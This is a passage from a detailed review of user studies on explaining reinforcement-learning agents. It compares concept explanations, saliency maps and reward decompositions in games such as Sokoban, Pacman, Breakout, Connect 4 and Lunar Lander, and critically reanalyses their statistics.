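The developers also reported 33 other decisions as abnormal, and other practitioners agreed about 27 of them. Only 6 of the 94 reports were therefore false alarms. This makes it unlikely that the developers found so many planted errors merely by objecting to everything. (Wu and colleagues give the rate of false alarms as 18.2%, which is 6 out of 33. As a share of all the reports, it is 6.4%.)

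Three features of the study make it hard to tell how much the concepts themselves helped. LangXRL let developers inspect the agent's past observations and edit them to see how its behavior changed, while the older method provided only text, so these extra tools could account for much of the advantage. Each developer also used both systems, and practice with one could have helped with the other. Finally, no group worked without explanations, so it is unclear how many of the errors an experienced developer would have found just by watching the agent.

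An overridden decision also differs from a flaw in the policy. One developer noticed errors when LangXRL highlighted a unit's low health but the unit attacked, because agents with low health normally hid. The explanation and the action conflicted because the researchers had replaced the action. An agent that had learned to attack at the wrong time might produce an explanation that matched its behavior. The 27 unplanted errors are more relevant to real flaws, although other practitioners had to judge that they were errors.

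LangXRL may also have helped some people adjust their trust. One participant learned from the explanations that the driving agent always ignored bicycles coming from the right, and planned to be very careful when using it. Good calibration requires this kind of selective distrust. The study's general measure provides weaker evidence. Seven end users rated whether they knew when the agent would work, and their median answer was 6 out of 7 with LangXRL and 5 with the older method. Such ratings can mislead, since people in the Ms. Pacman study were confident about goals they had misidentified.

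Another approach lets users ask questions in terms of concepts and answers them with video. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a system whose vocabulary an expert defines in advance. For a highway-driving agent, the vocabulary includes "lane 1" and "behind". A user might ask for clips that begin with the agent in lane 1 behind another car and end with it in lane 4. ASQ-IT translates the request into a logical formula, searches recordings of the agent and plays the matching clips.

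Letting users request clips of specific behaviors suits the search for faults because users can test their own suspicions. Someone who thinks the agent becomes dangerous after changing lanes can request clips of lane changes and look for exceptions. But users can find a fault this way only if the system's vocabulary can describe the conditions under which it appears.

An earlier paper, *ASQ-IT* (2023), describes a test of this kind with simulated faulty agents that drove normally until a trigger event, then either favored the top lane or tried to hit other cars. Participants had to choose the trigger from four options and describe how the behavior changed. Eight people used ASQ-IT, while five watched clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS, an existing method. These groups are too small for a reliable comparison. Even if all eight ASQ-IT users had identified the trigger correctly, the difference would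 have been statistically significant only if at least three of the other five had failed.

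## Do concept explanations work better than saliency maps?

Concept explanations did better than saliency maps in two user studies, but neither study asked participants to predict an agent's behavior. In one, people who read concept explanations learned a rule of a game faster. In the other, most people preferred a concept display and thought the agent behind it paid attention to sensible things. Saliency maps have barely improved people's predictions of agents, although they can expose flaws that no list of concepts would cover.

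### Learning a rule in Sokoban

Sreedharan and colleagues ran two tests of their method for explaining what is wrong with a user's alternative to a plan. A hundred students took part.

The first test measured preference and didn't include saliency maps. Forty students each saw a plan for Montezuma's Revenge or Sokoban, an alternative, and two explanations of what was wrong with the alternative. If the alternative failed, the plain explanation gave the failed action and the state where it failed, while the concept explanation gave a missing condition. If the alternative worked but its cost was too high, the plain explanation listed each action's exact cost, while the concept explanation linked costs to concepts, for example that pushing the box from a pink cell costs at least 10.

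For failed plans, 19 of 20 students found the concept explanation more useful. For expensive plans, the main results give 16 of 20, but the appendix gives 14 of 20. A majority of 16 would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01, two-sided), while 14 would not (p ≈ 0.12). Even the students who chose concept explanations rated their completeness only 3.5 out of 5 on average for failures and 3.2 for costs.

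The second test compared concept explanations with saliency maps. Students played a version of Sokoban in which the box can't be pushed until the player turns on a switch by stepping on a green cell. They had three minutes, and the fastest could earn a bonus. Anyone who tried to push the box with the switch off saw an explanation and had to start again.

One group read that the missing condition was the switch being on. The other group saw a saliency map, and the researchers told them it showed what an AI agent would focus on in that situation. The highlighted area always included the switch.

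| Explanation | People | Average time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | 23 | 43.8 seconds | 35.9 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.2 seconds | 52.6 |

Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and 0.038 for steps). The saliency group took three times as long but about one and a half times as many steps, so they spent about twice as long on each step. Perhaps they were trying to work out what the highlighting meant.

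The average time for the saliency group is imprecise, with a 95% margin of error of 62 seconds. This implies a standard deviation of about 150 seconds, which would be impossible if everyone had finished within three minutes. A few very slow players must have raised the average, so the number of steps is probably a better measure of the benefit.

The researchers also discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants didn't report looking at the explanation. Some of them may never have seen one, since a player who happened to step on the switch first would not have triggered the explanation. The results therefore apply to people who made the mistake and say they looked at the explanation.

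The concept explanations helped these people learn a rule of the game faster. The text named the missing condition, so they only had to act on it. The saliency map marked an area of the screen, and players had to work out for themselves that the green cell mattered, that it had to be on, and that their push had failed because it was off.

The saliency map was also poorly suited to the players' question. To make it, Sreedharan and colleagues trained an agent on the puzzle, blurred parts of the screen, and measured how the blurring changed the agent's estimate of its future reward. The blurring technique comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017). It can show which parts of the screen influence the agent's estimate, but the players wanted to know why their own push had failed.

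The researchers did not then ask anyone to predict what the trained agent would do. If they had shown both groups a new layout and asked where the agent would go first, people who had seen the agent's attention on the green cell might have answered "the switch" as often as people who had read the rule.

### Agreement between people and an agent

The second study tested Concept-PPO, an agent that Ji, Li and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Explain* (2025). It divides the game screen into small patches, filters out those it treats as irrelevant, and matches the rest to named concepts such as "ball" or "shield". The display colors each patch by concept, so viewers can see which parts of the screen the agent uses and which concept it matches to each.

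Concept-PPO learns these matches from people. Annotators first mark the concepts that the agent should consider on a sample of game screens. A separate network learns to imitate their marks and then supplies a target for each screen that the agent sees in training. The agent learns by minimizing

L = L_rl + ψL_expl

Here L_rl is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, L_expl measures how far the agent's explanation is from the target, and ψ sets the weight of L_expl. The agent therefore learns to earn points while attending to what the annotators would attend to. It scored higher on average than a standard agent in five of six Atari games and about the same in the sixth, Pong.

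Thirty people took part in the user study, which covered three of the games. They first chose the elements of each game that they thought were most important when playing. They then watched videos with explanations and chose the elements that the agent seemed to focus on. Besides Concept-PPO, they saw two kinds of saliency map. One used the blurring technique, and the other used gradients, which measure how sensitive the agent's output is to a tiny change in each pixel. (They also saw a third kind of display, from an agent with built-in attention, which matched their views poorly.)

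To score each explanation, Ji and colleagues listed the elements that more than half the participants thought were important, and those that more than half thought the agent was focusing on. The overlap is the number of elements on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlaps for saliency maps in this table follow from the percentages in the paper:

| Game | Important to most participants | Important to annotators | Concept-PPO | Gradient map | Blurring map |
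|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Player, ball, opponent | Player, ball, opponent | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Space Invaders | Player, aliens, laser, shield | Player, aliens, laser, shield, command ship | 1 | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| BattleZone | Radar, enemy, cross hair | Radar, enemy | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient map did as well as Concept-PPO in Pong, which has very few objects, but Concept-PPO did better in the two games with busier screens.

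However, the comparison is circular. Ji and colleagues trained the agent to attend to what one group of people considered important, then scored it on whether it seemed to attend to what another group considered important. A high score therefore shows mainly that the two groups agree about the game. In BattleZone, for example, the annotators left out the cross hair, which 75% of participants considered important. Only 20% thought the agent was focusing on it, and this disagreement accounts for Concept-PPO's entire shortfall in that game.

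Before judging what Concept-PPO was focusing on, participants also saw a list of the concepts it had learned to focus on and the color for each. They could score well by repeating the list. The saliency maps came with no such list.

The preference question had a similar problem. More than 70% of participants preferred Concept-PPO's explanations in Pong and Space Invaders, and more than 80% did in BattleZone. But the question asked which explanation best focused on reasonable regions that matched the participant's opinion and connected those regions to predefined concepts. Saliency maps can't connect regions to concepts, because they don't contain any.

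Agreement with people's views is a poor goal for an explanation, because an accurate explanation of an agent that works in unexpected ways would score badly. With the blurring map, 68% of participants thought the Pong agent was focusing on the score board, which lowered the map's overlap. If the agent really was responding to the score board, users would need to know that.

Training an agent to rely on the things people expect could still make it easier to predict. Ji and colleagues could have tested this by asking participants to predict the next moves of Concept-PPO and a standard agent. They would also have needed to check how much the colored patches helped, because the agent's actions depend only on each concept's average weight across the screen. Viewers can see where the ball is but not how its position changes that average.

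### What saliency maps add to watching the agent

Other experiments have tested saliency maps without comparing them to concept explanations, with mostly disappointing results. In the Ms. Pacman study by Towers and colleagues, people who used saliency maps to identify an agent's goal did slightly worse than guessing.

One reason is that, as with the skull in Montezuma's Revenge, an ordinary saliency map doesn't show the direction of an influence. In Greydanus and colleagues' method, the brightness of a location is

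S = ½‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

where u(I) is the list of scores the agent gives its possible actions for the original image, and u(I′) is the same list after blurring that location. Squaring the difference discards its sign.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, developed a version that keeps the sign. Their program finds each object on the screen by comparing the image with stored pictures of objects. It then paints over one object at a time and recalculates the value of the agent's action:

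w = Q(s, a) − Q(s_o, a)

Here s_o is the state without the object. A positive w means the object raises the action's value, as a pellet might, and a negative w means the object lowers it, as a dangerous ghost might. The map shades whole objects by their influence, which makes it similar to a concept explanation, although the objects have no labels.

Forty people tested the maps with a Ms. Pacman agent. In the first task, they watched a five-second clip and judged whether a set of three maps came from it. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half to 65.5% in the second. People could therefore connect information in the maps to the game, but not easily.

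In the second task, participants watched ten new clips, each of which stopped just before an important move, and predicted which way Pacman would go. After each clip, half of the participants saw three object maps from the final moments, and the other half saw ordinary screenshots of the same moments. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%.

This difference is not significant and amounts to less than one-sixth of a question per person. If the published margins are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −6 to +9 percentage points. The maps could have had a modest benefit that the study was too small to detect, but a large benefit is unlikely.

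The map group was also at a disadvantage because their three images didn't show the walls or identify the objects, as the screenshots did. Iyer and colleagues interpret the equal scores as a sign that each kind of image contains useful information that the other lacks. Giving a third group both kinds would have tested this.

The maps helped most when the agent behaved unlike a human player. In one clip, Pacman could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Of the people shown screenshots, 75% predicted that it would go for the cherry. Of those shown maps, 60% correctly predicted that it would go down, and their explanations mentioned the dark-shaded pellets. The map group also did better on one other clip, while the screenshot group did better on a third. A test of the overall pattern suggests that the maps' effect varied between clips (p = 0.005), although with ten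 clips to compare, one or two such differences could arise by chance.

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) asked whether saliency maps help people who can already watch an agent play. They trained three Pacman agents. One played for the normal score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants watched short clips of each agent.

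The clips were either sampled at random from the agent's play or selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS, which chooses varied moments when the agent's decision matters most. Half of each group saw the clips with a green saliency map on top. Participants then chose, from each pair of agents, the one they would want to play on their behalf. The table shows how often they chose the agent with the higher score.

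| Clips | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 54% | 65% |
| Important moments | 70% | 71% |

Without saliency maps, replacing random clips with better ones raised accuracy by 16 points, a significant improvement. Adding maps to the random clips raised it by 11 points, which was not quite significant (p = 0.062). Adding maps to the better clips made almost no difference.

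Participants also selected the objects that mattered most to each agent, losing points for wrong choices. With the better clips, saliency maps barely changed the average score (2.50 without maps and 2.55 with them). With random clips, people averaged 0.73 with maps and 1.50 without them. The published test was one-sided and could detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.07 for the decline, which is close to significance. Maps may therefore have misled some people when the clips showed little of the agent's strategy.

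The maps' one promising effect was on people's written descriptions of the agents' strategies. Among people who had seen the better clips, those with maps scored higher on average (2.13 versus 1.50, p = 0.088). Much of the gain came from noticing that the agents mainly attended to the area around Pacman. People who watched only the clips knew that Pacman was important but didn't realize that the agents used it as a main source of information.

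Huber and colleagues suggest several reasons why the maps didn't help more. The highlighting changed quickly as the video played, and fewer than a third of participants' justifications mentioned it. People also didn't know how to interpret it. In pilot studies, some thought an agent was good because its attention was spread across the screen, when it had not yet learned what to look at. Participants with advanced AI experience seemed to benefit more from the maps, but the comparison task included only 17 of them, spread over four groups.

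Words could solve these problems. With a sentence such as "the agent attends mostly to the area around Pacman", viewers wouldn't have to work out the useful finding from a moving patch of green. But someone would first have to recognize that the finding was worth stating.

### Flaws that nobody thought to name

The best argument for saliency maps is that they can highlight anything on the screen, while a concept explanation can mention only concepts that someone has chosen to define or label. This matters most when an agent relies on something that no one could reasonably be expected to include.

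Greydanus and colleagues created such a case in Breakout, a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of the screen. For one agent, the hints showed which move a strong player would probably make, so it could learn to copy them without learning the game. For the other, the hints were random. Both agents scored at or above typical human levels, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play.

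Thirty-one students watched videos of both agents, first without saliency maps and then with them, and said which had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video alone | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that ignored the hints (correct) | 11 (35%) | 18 (58%) |
| Agent that copied the hints | 15 (48%) | 8 (26%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16%) | 5 (16%) |

With the maps, 68% also correctly said that the flawed agent mainly used the hint pixels. Someone writing a list of concepts for Breakout would include the ball, the paddle and the bricks, but would have no reason to include a few odd pixels at the edge of the screen unless they already suspected the problem.

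No comparison group watched the videos twice without maps, so some of the improvement could come from a second viewing. The improvement is also statistically significant only if at most one student switched away from the correct answer, and the paper doesn't report how individual students changed their answers. The maps are still the most likely cause, because students who changed their answers generally said they had seen the flawed agent attending to "the green dots".

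The researchers found other oddities in agents that played badly. An agent in the racing game Enduro focused on the distant mountains instead of a nearby car. In Ms. Pacman, several partly trained agents seemed to follow the changing appearance of the corridors and ignored the ghosts, so the researchers checked the reward and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. A saliency map can give a developer a reason to investigate, even if it doesn't explain the behavior by itself.

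People may mistake a plausible interpretation of a saliency map for a finding. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collects claims that researchers have based on saliency maps. One claim, which nobody had tested by experiment, is that a Ms. Pacman agent stayed on the left of the maze because it had detected two ghosts on the upper right. The practice seems to have persisted. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still typically make maps for one agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

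This kind of interpretation is easy to check in a simulator. A researcher who thinks the agent is avoiding the two ghosts can remove them and see whether it still stays on the left. Researchers did the same in the road tests of CW-Net when they removed the traffic cone.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared how well concept explanations and saliency maps help people predict an agent's behavior. Das and colleagues tested concept explanations for Connect 4 with five groups, none of which saw a saliency map. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested saliency maps and reward decompositions, but not concept explanations.

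The closest to a direct comparison is the colored-shapes experiment in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, where people who read explanations in words did better than people who saw a heatmap, but not significantly. The researchers would have needed about 55 people in each group, rather than about 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. The groups differed more clearly in their opinions. Judging by their comments, 17 of the 21 people who read explanations in words found them useful, compared with 6 of the 19 who saw the heatmap.

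The heatmap was also not a saliency map, because it showed expected rewards rather than which parts of the image influenced the agent's choice. Someone could predict a route from it by finding the path with the highest values, which an ordinary saliency map doesn't allow.

Results from separate experiments can't replace a direct comparison. In the first study, causal explanations of the StarCraft agent raised prediction accuracy by 15 points, while Iyer and colleagues' saliency maps raised it by 1.5 points. But the games, the agents and the information available to the comparison groups all differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the use of words.

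Iyer and colleagues suggest using object maps to generate sentences such as "I chose to go right to avoid the ghost". Researchers could show one group the map and another a sentence based on the same numbers, then remove both and ask participants to predict the agent's moves in new situations. The comparison would be fair because both groups would have received the same underlying information, so a difference in how well they predicted would show whether people learn more about an agent from words or from a picture.

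## Do concept explanations work better than reward decompositions and action values?

Concept explanations improved people's own play at Connect 4 more than action values did. No published study seems to have compared concept explanations with reward decompositions for helping people predict an agent's behavior. Reward decompositions help people work out what an agent values. In the main experiment that also asked people to predict the agent's decisions, reward decompositions helped with a few decisions but made no clear difference overall.

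### Splitting a driving decision into three parts

Suppose a simulated car in the middle lane of a highway can either speed up or move right. Its designer rewards it for changing lanes, driving fast and being in the right-hand lane. For each action, the agent estimates how much of each reward it will receive in the future (the numbers are invented):

| Action | Changing lanes | Driving fast | Right-hand lane | Total |
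|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 8 | 4 | 28 | 40 |
| Speed up | 5 | 9 | 20 | 34 |
| Difference | +3 | −5 | +8 | +6 |

The agent moves right because that action has the highest total. The bottom row shows that it expects to lose 5 in speed but gain 3 from changing lanes and 8 from the right-hand lane. Saulières also describes a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps the fewest advantages needed to outweigh the disadvantages. Here the right-hand lane is enough, because its gain of 8 is more than the loss of 5 in speed.

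That sentence could count as a concept explanation, because "in the right-hand lane" fits the broad definition of a concept and meets all three of Das and colleagues' requirements. In Lunar Lander, Das and colleagues took their concepts directly from the game's reward function, so their explanations name parts of the reward without giving the amounts.

The two kinds of explanation still differ in what they can include. A reward decomposition gives amounts, which show how the agent weighs one goal against another. But it omits anything that doesn't itself increase or decrease the reward, as the table for Montezuma's Revenge omitted the skull.

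*TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to help divide the reward. The model reads the reward function's code, identifies its meaningful parts and rewrites the code to report each one separately. The model also names the parts, and because it is good at choosing ordinary words, the decompositions become even more like concept explanations.

### What reward bars taught people about a tank

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested reward decompositions and saliency maps on the same agent. The researchers built a strategy game in which the agent controls a tank and repeatedly chooses which of the objects around it to attack. It gains points when enemies suffer damage and loses points when friends do. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health.

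The reward had six parts, covering damage to and destruction of enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. The display showed one bar per part for each of four possible actions, 24 bars in all.

The participants were 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. Each saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they looked at the game map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and only then saw its choice and any explanation. The predictions therefore tested what people had learned from earlier explanations.

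At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions to measure participants' mental models. They gave 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximizes its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added small bonuses for finer insights and subtracted points for misconceptions.

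People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group, who saw neither (p = 0.005). The paper shows the scores only in a chart, but its test statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, with a standard deviation of about 31. Neither explanation alone improved scores significantly over the control group.

Each group had only about 31 people, so the study could have missed a benefit from reward bars without saliency maps. The 62 people who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, scored significantly higher than the 62 who didn't (p = 0.012). People who saw saliency maps also scored higher than those who didn't, but the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.086). If scores varied about as much in every group, the differences were roughly 14 points for reward bars and 9 for saliency maps.

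Much of the advantage of reward bars came from one idea, that the agent maximizes its score. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen the bars. That is 58% of the people with bars, compared with 16% of those without. Because the idea was worth 25 points, this difference accounts for about 10 of the bars' 14-point advantage. The idea is correct, but it is true of almost any agent trained by reward, and the bars practically display it. Someone who knows it still has to work out which target the agent expects to earn the most.

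The bars also exposed a flaw. A separate neural network estimated each part c of the reward, and learned by adjusting its estimate after every action:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q_c(s, a) + α(R_c(s, a) + γQ_c(s′, a′))

Here R_c is the reward of that kind that the agent just received, α sets the size of the adjustment, and a′ is the action the agent takes in the next state s′. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random to explore, so it occasionally attacked its friends, and its estimates came to include those penalties. The trained agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no alternative, but it still expected large losses from doing so. Anderson and colleagues call this paranoia.

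Only eight of the 62 participants who saw reward bars described the paranoia, and no one without the bars did. The highest-scoring participant concluded that the agent chose the targets that would damage it most because it expected a long life to cause great harm to its friends. An ordinary saliency map would not reveal this flaw, because the agent was attending to the right objects but predicting the wrong consequences. The bars were faithful because the agent did choose by adding up these numbers, even though some of them were poor forecasts.

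The results for prediction were much less favorable. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and no group's accuracy improved over the 14 decisions. These were the clearest patterns:

| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of people without explanations predicted correctly |
| 6, 9 and 11 | People without explanations did best, and people with both did worst |
| 10 and 12 | No group did better than guessing |
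| 3, 4 and 7 | Both groups with reward bars did best, but at 4 and 7 no group did better than guessing |

Only decisions 3, 4 and 7 had enemy tanks. Many people expected the agent to defend a friendly city from a tank, but it ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. None of the six parts of the reward was for destroying a tank, so the names of the bars may have been as helpful as their heights. Of the 19 people who predicted decision 4 correctly, 13 had seen reward bars, but they were only 21% of the people who saw them.

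The reasons people gave for their predictions may explain why the reward bars didn't help more. Over the 14 decisions, people who saw only reward bars based an average of 3.5 predictions on what they thought the next explanation would look like, compared with 1.0 for people who saw only saliency maps. The reward-bar group also referred to the current game map less often than the control group did (9.1 times versus 11.6). Predicting this way requires guessing the heights of the bars in a new situation, and the old bars don't show how the situation determines them. At decision 10, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong.

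Anderson and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether reward bars helped people predict the agent. They advise against averaging the results over all 14 decisions, because an explanation that helps in one situation and misleads in another would appear to have no effect.

People who saw the bars also reported significantly higher mental demand on a standard workload questionnaire than people who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007), a difference of about half a standard deviation. People with both explanations felt more time pressure than the separate effects of bars and maps would predict (p ≈ 0.03, two-sided). Anderson and colleagues report in their earlier account of the experiment that this group ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

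Some of this burden may come from the number of saliency maps, since people with both explanations could look at four rows of them, while the saliency group had only one. The extra maps might also have contributed to the higher mental-model scores, so the benefit may not have come only from combining two kinds of explanation.

### Reading an agent's priorities

If reward bars are better at showing what an agent values than what it will do, they should be most useful in a test about values. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two such tests, one with 127 people using a highway-driving game and one with 159 people using Pacman. The researchers trained several agents for each game with different rewards. For each pair of reward parts, such as speeding up and changing lanes, participants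 said which one the agent prioritized or that it was indifferent. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time.

Every participant saw a policy summary, a selection of situations that shows how the agent behaves. Half saw situations that the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm selected because the agent's choice mattered most in them, and the rest saw randomly sampled situations. Within each group, half saw the situations as short videos and half saw still images with reward bars.

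Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both games, whichever way the situations were selected. Selecting important situations helped only Pacman participants without reward bars. Combining the two was not significantly better than reward bars alone in either game. *GANterfactual-RL* reports that people with reward bars scored 60% of the maximum, so they still made many mistakes.

The combination looked more useful when an agent's priorities were close together. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The table shows how often people identified its priorities correctly in such close cases:

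| Explanation | Random situations | Important situations |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 18% | 26% |
| Images with reward bars | 44% | 55% |

The 11-point gain in the bottom row is uncertain because the margins of error overlap. In Pacman, the hardest agent slightly preferred eating blue ghosts to eating ordinary pills. People who were shown important situations recognized this preference about 30% of the time, with or without the bars, which is no better than guessing.

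Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have been too well suited to their task. Participants had to say which reward mattered more to the agent, and the bars showed which reward was larger.

The correct answers in Pacman also depended partly on the same numbers. The researchers couldn't infer the agents' priorities from the rewards alone. A blue ghost was worth at least 20 and a normal pill only 1, yet an agent trained on these rewards concentrated on pills because the maze had so many of them. The researchers therefore determined each agent's preferences from its actions and value estimates over several full games. People who saw reward bars were shown some of the evidence used to set the correct answers.

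The result may depend on naming the parts of the reward. The reward summary that Towers and colleagues tested in Ms. Pacman split expected reward by time step instead of by type, and it mostly helped people recognize the one agent with negative rewards. A viewer who sees a reward of 1 arriving in three steps can't tell whether it is for a dot or an energy pill.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) tried to show how an action leads to its rewards, which reward bars also leave out. Their method, COViz, forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it continue normally for a few steps. A video shows the resulting path next to the one the agent chose. The researchers again asked people which of two rewards each driving agent prioritized.

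| Explanation | Correct in first study (115 people) | Correct in second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy summary only | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. In the second study, everyone saw the combination last, so practice could have improved their results with it, but in the first, each person saw only one kind of explanation.

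It is less clear how useful each explanation was by itself. Amitai and colleagues describe both as better than random. That would be true if participants could also answer that the agent was indifferent, as in the earlier studies, because guessing would then be right 33% of the time. If there were only two possible answers, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and participants who saw only one of the explanations did worse than that.

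In the second study, people again tended to dislike the explanations that helped them most. Of the 49 participants, 26 ranked the combination last and 28 ranked the videos first, although accuracy was lowest with the videos. One person who saw the combination called it "too confusing".

These studies show that people can use reward bars to compare an agent's priorities, especially if they also see where its actions lead. Amitai and colleagues describe the task as predicting preferences, but participants did not have to predict the agent's next action.

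### Connect 4 with reasons or with numbers

Das and colleagues tested concept explanations against action values without any named parts. Their system, State2Explanation, learns to match game moves with explanations. One neural network turns a move into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the text of an explanation. Training adjusts both networks to minimize

L = (1/N) Σ (‖m_i − e_i‖ − y_i)²

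where m_i and e_i are the two lists for example i, and y_i is 0 if the explanation fits the move and 1 if it doesn't. Matching pairs therefore end up close together, and mismatched pairs about 1 apart. To explain a new move, the system finds the explanation whose list is closest.

The researchers wrote the explanations and the rules that match them to moves in the training data. They wrote nine explanations for Connect 4, where players drop pieces into columns and try to get four in a row. Examples include playing column 4 because it provides center dominance and playing column 6 because it blocks the opponent from winning.

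The rules depend only on the board, so the same move would get the same explanation whoever made it. The explanation describes what the move achieves, but it doesn't come from the agent's own calculations. State2Explanation also gives an agent extra reward during training when its moves match useful concepts, which helped the Connect 4 agent learn faster.

In the user study, 75 beginners at Connect 4 played three scored games, watched an expert play three games, then played three more. The expert was a trained agent, but the researchers didn't tell participants this. Each of five groups had 15 people and saw different information about the expert's moves:

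| Information about each move | Average change in score per move |
|---|---|
| None | −0.04 |
| The move | −0.04 |
| The move and the values of all possible moves | −0.10 |
| The move and a concept explanation from State2Explanation | +0.22 |
| The move and the correct concept explanation | +0.26 |

The type of explanation had a significant effect (F(4, 70) = 8.56, p < 0.001). State2Explanation's concept explanations did significantly better than no information, the move alone and the action values. The published averages and standard deviations imply a smaller statistic, F ≈ 6.4. At that value, the advantage over action values would still be significant, but the advantages over no information and the move alone would narrowly miss significance.

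Action values show which move the agent prefers and by how much, but they don't show a learner what to look for on the next board. A concept such as "blocks the opponent from winning" applies to many boards, so it is plausible that people learned more from the concept explanations.

But the way Das and colleagues scored the games favored the concept groups. The score was the average reward per move under the same function that they used to train the agent:

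| Result of the participant's move | Points |
|---|---|
| Winning | 10 |
| Blocking an opponent's win | 5 |
| Making three in a row | 1 |
| Taking the center | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The explanations taught the concepts of taking the center and making rows of three, and someone who learned them would score higher even if they won no more games. State2Explanation's advantage over action values was 0.32 points per move, or about 5 points over a 15-move game, which is the value of one extra block. The advantage could also come from a few more wins, but the score doesn't separate these possibilities.

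The study also tested participants' own play rather than their ability to predict the expert, so its results show what they learned about Connect 4. People in every group, including those given no information, tended to agree that their play had improved.

During training of the Connect 4 agent, State2Explanation retrieved the wrong explanation 13.9% of the time, most often with blocks and with rows of three that the opponent had already blocked. These errors didn't significantly slow the agent's learning.

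Das and colleagues didn't measure the error rate in the games that participants watched, but they compared the scores of people given State2Explanation's explanations with those of people given correct ones. The difference was only 0.04 and not significant. With 15 people in each group, however, the margin of error is about 0.18, so wrong explanations could still have removed much of the benefit.

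### Too many reasons in Lunar Lander

The second study shows that naming concepts is not enough. In Lunar Lander, the agent chooses many times a second which engine to fire, if any, and several concepts apply to nearly every action. One explanation might be that firing the left engine moves the lander closer to the center, reduces its speed, reduces its tilt and saves main fuel. The next explanation, a moment later, would be almost the same.

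Das and colleagues shortened the explanations in two ways. Filtering removes concepts that are not urgent, such as sideways position when the lander is within 0.15 units of the center. Grouping merges a repeated pattern into one sentence, such as an instruction to alternate the left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce tilt.

The study had 105 participants in seven groups of 15, who watched the expert play one game between their own scored games.

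| Information about each action | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| None | −0.05 |
| The action | −0.05 |
| The action and the values of all possible actions | −0.07 |
| Full concept explanation | −0.04 |
| Filtered concept explanation | +0.03 |
| Grouped concept explanation | +0.10 |
| Filtered and grouped concept explanation | +0.16 |

Only the explanations that were both filtered and grouped did significantly better than no information, the action alone and the action values. They also did significantly better than the full concept explanations, which had almost no effect. The advantage in this game therefore depended on selecting the right concepts at the right moment. Filtering has much the same purpose as a minimal sufficient explanation, which leaves out reasons that aren't needed to explain the choice.

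The scoring again matched the lessons, though for a different reason. Das and colleagues built their concepts from Lunar Lander's standard reward function, so participants read about tilt, speed and position and then received scores that depended on those same factors.

Neither study tested a reward decomposition. The action values were single totals, and only the concept explanations named a purpose. The results therefore can't show whether people learned more because they read words instead of numbers or because they learned what the numbers were for. Das and colleagues liken the action values to Sreedharan and colleagues' cost explanations, but some of those explanations tied a cost to a concept.

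Lunar Lander would be a good environment for this comparison because its reward already has named parts. One group could read that an action reduces tilt, while another could see how much future reward the agent expects from reducing tilt. Both groups could then predict which engine the agent would fire next.

The colored-shapes experiment came closest to making this comparison using people's predictions, but it tested explanations in words against average action values that were also totals. If the researchers had split those values into parts, a large negative bar labeled "blue squares" would have given people almost all the information that the words did.

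## Can a concept explanation help if its concepts are wrong or incomplete?

A mistaken concept explanation can still help people predict an agent if the agent acts on the same mistake. The explanation is more likely to mislead them if the agent never used the concept, or if the vocabulary has no word for what the agent responds to. Researchers can detect some of these faults automatically, but no published experiment seems to have measured how they affect people's predictions of an agent. The closest evidence comes from ratings of a simulated self-driving car and from experiments with classifiers, which label single inputs instead of taking a series of actions.

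### Three faults and the forecasts they produce

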